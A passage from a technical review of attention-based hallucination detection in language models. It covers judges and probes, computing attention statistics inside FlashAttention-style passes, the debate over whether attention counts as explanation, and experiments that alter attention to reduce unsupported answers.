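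An alternative to attention signals is to ask a model directly whether the context supports the answer. Volodichev and colleagues tested nine models with 4 to 9 billion parameters as judges, using the probability of the word "True" as the score. Qwen3.5-9B was the best judge on every dataset.

| Detector | RAGTruth questions, F1 | HaluBench, F1 | TRIVIA+, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B as a judge | 0.623 | 0.755 | 0.655 |
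| 0.6B reader, hidden states and seven attention statistics | 0.637 | 0.698 | 0.613 |
| 4B reader, hidden states and sink scores | 0.566 | 0.776 | 0.674 |

The readers' leads are small. Baseline F1 is high on HaluBench, where models that rank answers no better than chance still score about 0.62. The judge also has the highest AUROC on RAGTruth, at 0.909.

Training explains some of the probes' success. They were trained on 2,263 to 4,206 labelled answers from the same benchmark they were tested on, while the judge's prompt contained at most eight examples. Volodichev and colleagues did not test these probes across datasets. Since every trained detector discussed above lost accuracy on new datasets, a judge may well be the better choice when no labels from the new domain are available.

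Larger judges also perform better. In Chen and colleagues' tests on TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.694, compared with 0.674 for the 4B reader. Neither comparison includes a leading model from 2026.

Probes have a clearer advantage over judges built on the same model. For each of the four Qwen3 models, a probe using hidden states and sink scores beat the model's own prompted verdict on every dataset. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest, was at chance as a judge, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.50, while a probe on it reached 0.80 to 0.87. Its internal states evidently contain information about support that its answers don't reflect.

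### Why fast attention never stores the matrix

The memory needed to store a layer's attention weights grows with the square of the text length. With 32 heads, a layer needs about 1 GB at 4,000 tokens and 64 GB at 32,000. FlashAttention avoids storing the weights by processing the text in blocks and discarding each block's scores after use. For each row, it keeps only a running sum of the exponentials of the scores and a running weighted sum of the value vectors, then divides the second sum by the first at the end.

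Volodichev and colleagues add a few more running sums. For "rain" in the earlier example, the scores on the five tokens are 0, 2, 1, 0 and −1, and their exponentials add up to S = 12.48. Three further sums give the main statistics:

- The exponentials of the three context tokens add up to 11.11, so context mass is 11.11/12.48 = 0.89.
- Each exponential multiplied by its score gives a sum of 17.13, so entropy is ln S − 17.13/S = 1.15 nats.
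- The squared exponentials add up to 64.1, so effective support is S²/64.1 = 2.43.

The maximum weight is the largest exponential divided by S, or 0.59. (The actual program subtracts the largest score so far to keep the exponentials from overflowing, and rescales the sums when a larger score appears.)

Other statistics need more work:

| Computation | Statistics | Detectors that use them |
|---|---|---|
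| During the attention pass | Context mass, entropy, effective support, maximum weight | Lookback Lens |
| A few lookups per token afterwards | Weight on the token itself, the previous token or the first token | LLM-Check, RAUQ |
| A second pass over the scores | Total attention each token receives | SinkProbe, INTRYGUE |
| The stored matrix | Graph statistics | TOHA |

Computing the total attention a token receives requires a second pass, because the total adds weights from different rows and each row's S is unknown until that row is complete. TOHA needs the matrix only for its exact score, and the close approximation from maximum weights would take almost no extra computation.

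### Measured overhead

Computing all the statistics in the first three rows for every head of Qwen3-8B added 16 percent to the time of a forward pass at 2,000 tokens and 1.4 percent at 35,000. For Qwen3-0.6B, the overhead fell from about 170 percent to 6 percent between the same lengths, although the whole pass at 2,000 tokens still took under 100 milliseconds.

The percentage falls mainly because much of the added time is fixed. On very short inputs, the statistics raised the time for Qwen3-8B from 33 to 108 milliseconds, but the graphics processor's working time rose only from 13 to 18 milliseconds. Most of the rest of the increase came from running Python code, and better engineering could remove most of that time.

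For a 785-token response in a 7,200-token text, the usual approach of storing one layer's response rows at a time added 2.1 gigabytes of memory and 501 milliseconds. The new method added 23 megabytes and 53 milliseconds. It was also more accurate, because the usual approach rounds every weight before adding them. In the worst case tested, this rounding shifted effective support by an average of 5.3 tokens.

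These figures exclude the reader's forward pass, which requires extra computation whenever the reader did not write the answer. The program also needs the complete response, so it can't yet flag a token while the model is still writing.

### Roughness in the same pass

Roughness could use the same method, although Volodichev and colleagues do not compute it. It depends on squared weights, which the pass already accumulates for effective support, and on products of neighbouring weights. Those products need only neighbouring scores:

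p_j p_(j+1) = exp(s_j + s_(j+1)) / S²

For "rain", the context scores are 0, 2 and 1, so the running sum is e² + e³ = 27.5. Dividing by S² gives 0.176 for the neighbour products, and the roughness is 0.40. At the boundary between two blocks, the program would have to carry over one score per row. The theorem of Volodichev and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when each term depends on a single score, but the extension is small.

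The frequency filters of Qi and colleagues differ in the computing resources they need. The Laplacian combines three neighbouring weights and the wavelet eight, so each needs one running sum and a few scores carried over. The Fourier filter needs separate sums for every frequency it keeps, about 84 numbers per head and response token for a context of 840 tokens, and more for longer contexts. The wavelet detector was within about 0.01 of the Fourier detector on single tokens, so it would be more practical for long documents.

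## Whether attention weights show which evidence the model used

Mass, entropy, sink scores and high-frequency energy all depend on the assumption that a head's weight on a token shows how much the model used that token. There are two main reasons to doubt this. First, the weight is only one of two factors that determine what a head passes on. Second, the token's representation may already contain information from elsewhere in the text when the head attends to it.

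### Large weights on small vectors

As Binkowski and colleagues noted about attention sinks, a large weight on a short value vector contributes little to a head's output. This can also happen with ordinary words. In the "rainy season" example, "rain" gives weights of 0.59 to "rainy" and 0.22 to "season". If their value vectors have lengths of 0.2 and 1.5, their contributions have lengths of 0.12 and 0.33, so "season" contributes more.

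Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose measuring attention by the length of these contributions. They write a head's output for token i as

y_i = Σ_j p_ij f(x_j)

where x_j is the representation of token j and f turns it into the vector that the head adds to the model's state. Norm-weighted attention is the length of p_ij f(x_j).

They tested this on BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. In one head, the length of f(x) ranged from about 1 to about 13. The marker that separates two passages received large weights but contributed little, because its vectors tended to be short where its weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for this marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Raw weights are therefore most misleading for attention sinks. A head with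 a context mass of 0.89 may pass on almost nothing from the context if most of that mass is on a start token.

Ogasa and Arase's detector already scales weights this way, but length is an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. Two contributions of length 0.3 that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector may point in a direction that barely affects the next word.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

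Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They mainly studied BiLSTMs, older networks that read a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. They ran three tests:

1. **Agreement with other measures.** They compared the weights with gradients and with the change in the prediction after deleting each word. For film reviews, the rank correlations were about 0.37 and 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings.
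2. **Shuffled weights.** They randomly reassigned each text's weights to its words 100 times. For one negative review, the median change in the predicted probability was only 0.006.
3. **Alternative weights.** They searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found nearly opposite weights.

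In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that shuffling attention weights reveals little when a task doesn't need attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on classifying news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on finding diabetes diagnoses in hospital records. They also objected that choosing new weights separately for each text leaves too much freedom. They could still train whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, but the attention weights differed less from the originals than those chosen separately for each text.

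Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave different sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, its F1 was 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.503 with the alternative weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights therefore carried information about which words mattered, although the alternative weights worked equally well on one of the four datasets. They conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation of a prediction, but not necessarily the one true account of how the model reached it.

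A detector can work whether or not attention weights show which evidence the model used, since it only needs a statistic that differs between supported and hallucinated text. The question matters more when someone uses the weights to show a reader which sentence an answer came from, or changes the weights to try to prevent hallucinations.

Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights inside the model, which tests whether the prediction depends on their placement. The shuffling test proposed earlier for the frequency detector changes only the detector's inputs, so it tests whether the placement of the weights helps predict hallucination, and it could easily give a different result.

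The results for BiLSTMs may not apply to transformers, where attention is the only way for information to move between positions. In a more recent test, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, 2025) removed random parts of the input, measured how much the probability of the response changed, and trained one coefficient per head to predict the change from the head's attention to each part. They trained on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each.

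On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, this worked about as well as running many removals for every new example. Averaging the weights over all heads worked poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Attention can therefore indicate which text influenced a response, once training has identified which heads to rely on. But text can influence a response without supporting it. In the ultrasound error, the passage probably influenced the wrong numbers strongly, since both appear in it.

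### Evidence that arrives through other tokens

As the attention rollout example showed, information can reach one token through another. In "The museum opened in 1932. Its architect was Anna Berg", the representation of "Its" may contain information about "museum", which a head in a later layer can get by attending to "Its". The head's weight on "museum" then understates how much the model relies on that word.

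Evidence can also reach the answer through text the model writes along the way. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) studied how models combine evidence from a series of letters. When the models reasoned in writing first, the letters influenced the answer more evenly, but attention from the final position still fell mostly on the first and last letters. In selected examples, the final answer attended to counts the model had written down.

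*Echoes as Anchors* (2026) found something similar in maths problems solved by a small reasoning model. The model attended more to its own restatement of the problem in correct solutions and more to the original question in wrong ones. The difference in attention to the original question was significant at 22 of the first 32 answer positions. A detector that treats attention to the prompt as a sign of grounding would rank the wrong solutions above the correct ones.

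In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed particular attention links to find out what intermediate tokens pass on. They gave Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, 100 names in five short prompts, such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name. They removed each link by setting its weight to zero after the softmax, which left the other weights in that row unchanged.

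| Links removed | Result |
|---|---|
| From the other prompt tokens to the name | Nearly half of answers named the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two prompts, many were wrong or gave no name |
| From the answer position to the name | Almost all answers were wrong or gave no name |
| The same, with a fitting description after the name, such as "a physicist" | More answers were right, but most were still wrong |
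| The same, with a wrong description or "a human" | Little or no improvement |

The surrounding tokens generally did not store the name (second row), but they still mattered (first row) because they guided later attention to it. In the two prompts with the most failures, cutting the surrounding tokens' links to the name also sharply reduced the answer position's attention to the name in late layers. When He and colleagues restored that attention, almost all answers again named the right person.

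This is fairly good news for attention-based detection, since the model usually had to attend to the original word to copy it. However, when He and colleagues allowed access to the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers, the model never recovered it from windows in the first half of its layers. Two groups of layers in the second half, one around layer 20 and one near the end, did most of the copying. A statistic averaged over all layers therefore includes many heads whose attention to the name does not directly copy it into the answer.

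The experiments cover one model and prompts of a few sentences. The result with "a physicist" suggests that facts closely tied to the surrounding text can pass through other tokens, and long documents probably offer more such paths.

### Identical weights, different effects

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies how irrelevant text harms a model's answers. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the model's score for "Berlin", although the added sentence suggests no other capital.

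One experiment replaced the value that certain heads read at one token while holding all the attention weights fixed. The heads' output shifted towards the replacement token. Mass, entropy and roughness stayed the same, so they could not have been used to detect this shift.

A second experiment compared two ways to repair the damage in the middle layers. Blocking attention from the final position to the irrelevant text raised the score for the right answer by at most 0.17. Replacing the same heads' outputs with those from a run without the irrelevant text recovered 41 to 90 percent of the loss. So most of the damage in these layers did not come from direct attention to the irrelevant words. In the heads most associated with the damage, irrelevant words promoted related words, but "Berlin" lost support mainly because the heads took less from the question.

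A model's internal states can also encode the right answer when its output is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final-layer states from trials in which the model picked the wrong candidate. In one setting, the probe found the right answer 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for guessing. The information had reached the last layer, so the failure came after retrieval.

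Models that process images can also attend to evidence without using it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deep layers attended more to the relevant part of the image than to the rest, whether or not the answer was right. In *Magnifying What Matters* (2026), where models read text from images, attention to the evidence was only slightly lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Changing attention to see whether hallucination changes

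The most direct evidence that attention mass affects hallucination comes from Sahay, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*. When a detector signals risk, their system adds a number b to the scores of all context tokens in selected heads before the softmax. A context mass of M becomes

M′ = e^b M / (e^b M + 1 − M)

The intervention increases all context weights within a modified head by the same factor. This raises the head's attention mass on the context but doesn't change the relative weights within the context, so entropy and effective support over the context stay the same.

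The hallucination rate fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points across four models and four datasets, including RAGTruth. This supports a causal role for attention mass, but not strongly. Sahay and colleagues list a control that applies the same change to random heads but give no results for it, and they report no error bars. The change may also be tiny. In their main algorithm, the added numbers sum to at most 1 across 16 heads per layer, an average of 0.06 per head, which would raise a mass of 0.50 to only about 0.52. (Another description in the paper implies a larger change.)

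Kukreja and colleagues also changed attention weights directly, by stopping the final position from attending to the context in about ten heads. They chose heads that seemed to cause interference and were not needed for retrieving useful evidence. Across four tasks with added irrelevant material, this recovered an average of 57 percent of the lost accuracy. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also retrieve useful evidence, recovered only 31 percent.

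More attention to the supplied text is therefore not always better. The softmax also redistributes the blocked attention. If a head gave 0.4 of its attention to the blocked text, its other weights grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Kukreja and colleagues found that both removing the blocked text and increasing the other weights contributed to the benefit. They measured accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that the model added fewer unsupported statements.

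Other interventions improve faithfulness without changing attention weights directly. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant Context Anchoring*, lengthen the value vectors of context tokens that match the current query. A token with score s has its vector multiplied by

1 + γ ln(1 + e^s)

With γ at 0.04, a score of 2 lengthens the vector by 8.5 percent and a score of −2 by only 0.5 percent. On NQ-Swap, where passages contain altered facts, the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that matched the passage rose from 60.6 to 64.5 percent. With γ at 0.12, it fell to 52.1 percent. Zhao and colleagues chose γ using this dataset, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

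They present this as evidence that the model attends to the right words but receives too weak a signal from them. The experiment can't fully separate the two factors, because multiplying a value vector by 1.085 has the same effect on the head's output as multiplying its weight by 1.085. It does show that faithfulness can change without an initial change in the softmax weights, although weights in later layers may then shift.

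Two further results provide little evidence about the attention weights themselves. Kuleshova and colleagues disabled induction heads by replacing their whole output, and the probability of correct answers fell. This shows that the heads matter, but not that their attention mass or entropy does. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 365 examples to quote the context more. Faithfulness improved considerably, but training changed the whole model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the attention weights alone.

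None of these interventions changes entropy while holding mass fixed. An experiment could do this by raising each of a head's context weights to a power, then rescaling them to their original total. A power above 1 would concentrate the attention, and a power below 1 would spread it out.

Smoothness is different because a head's output is a sum, which does not depend on which tokens are neighbours. If the weights and value vectors of row B in the museum caption moved together into the arrangement of row A, roughness would fall from 0.16 to 0.04, but the head's output would stay the same. Word order influences which tokens get the weight, but once the weights and vectors are set, roughness has no further effect on the output. Roughness can therefore be a sign that a head is attending to the wrong tokens, but it cannot itself cause a hallucination.
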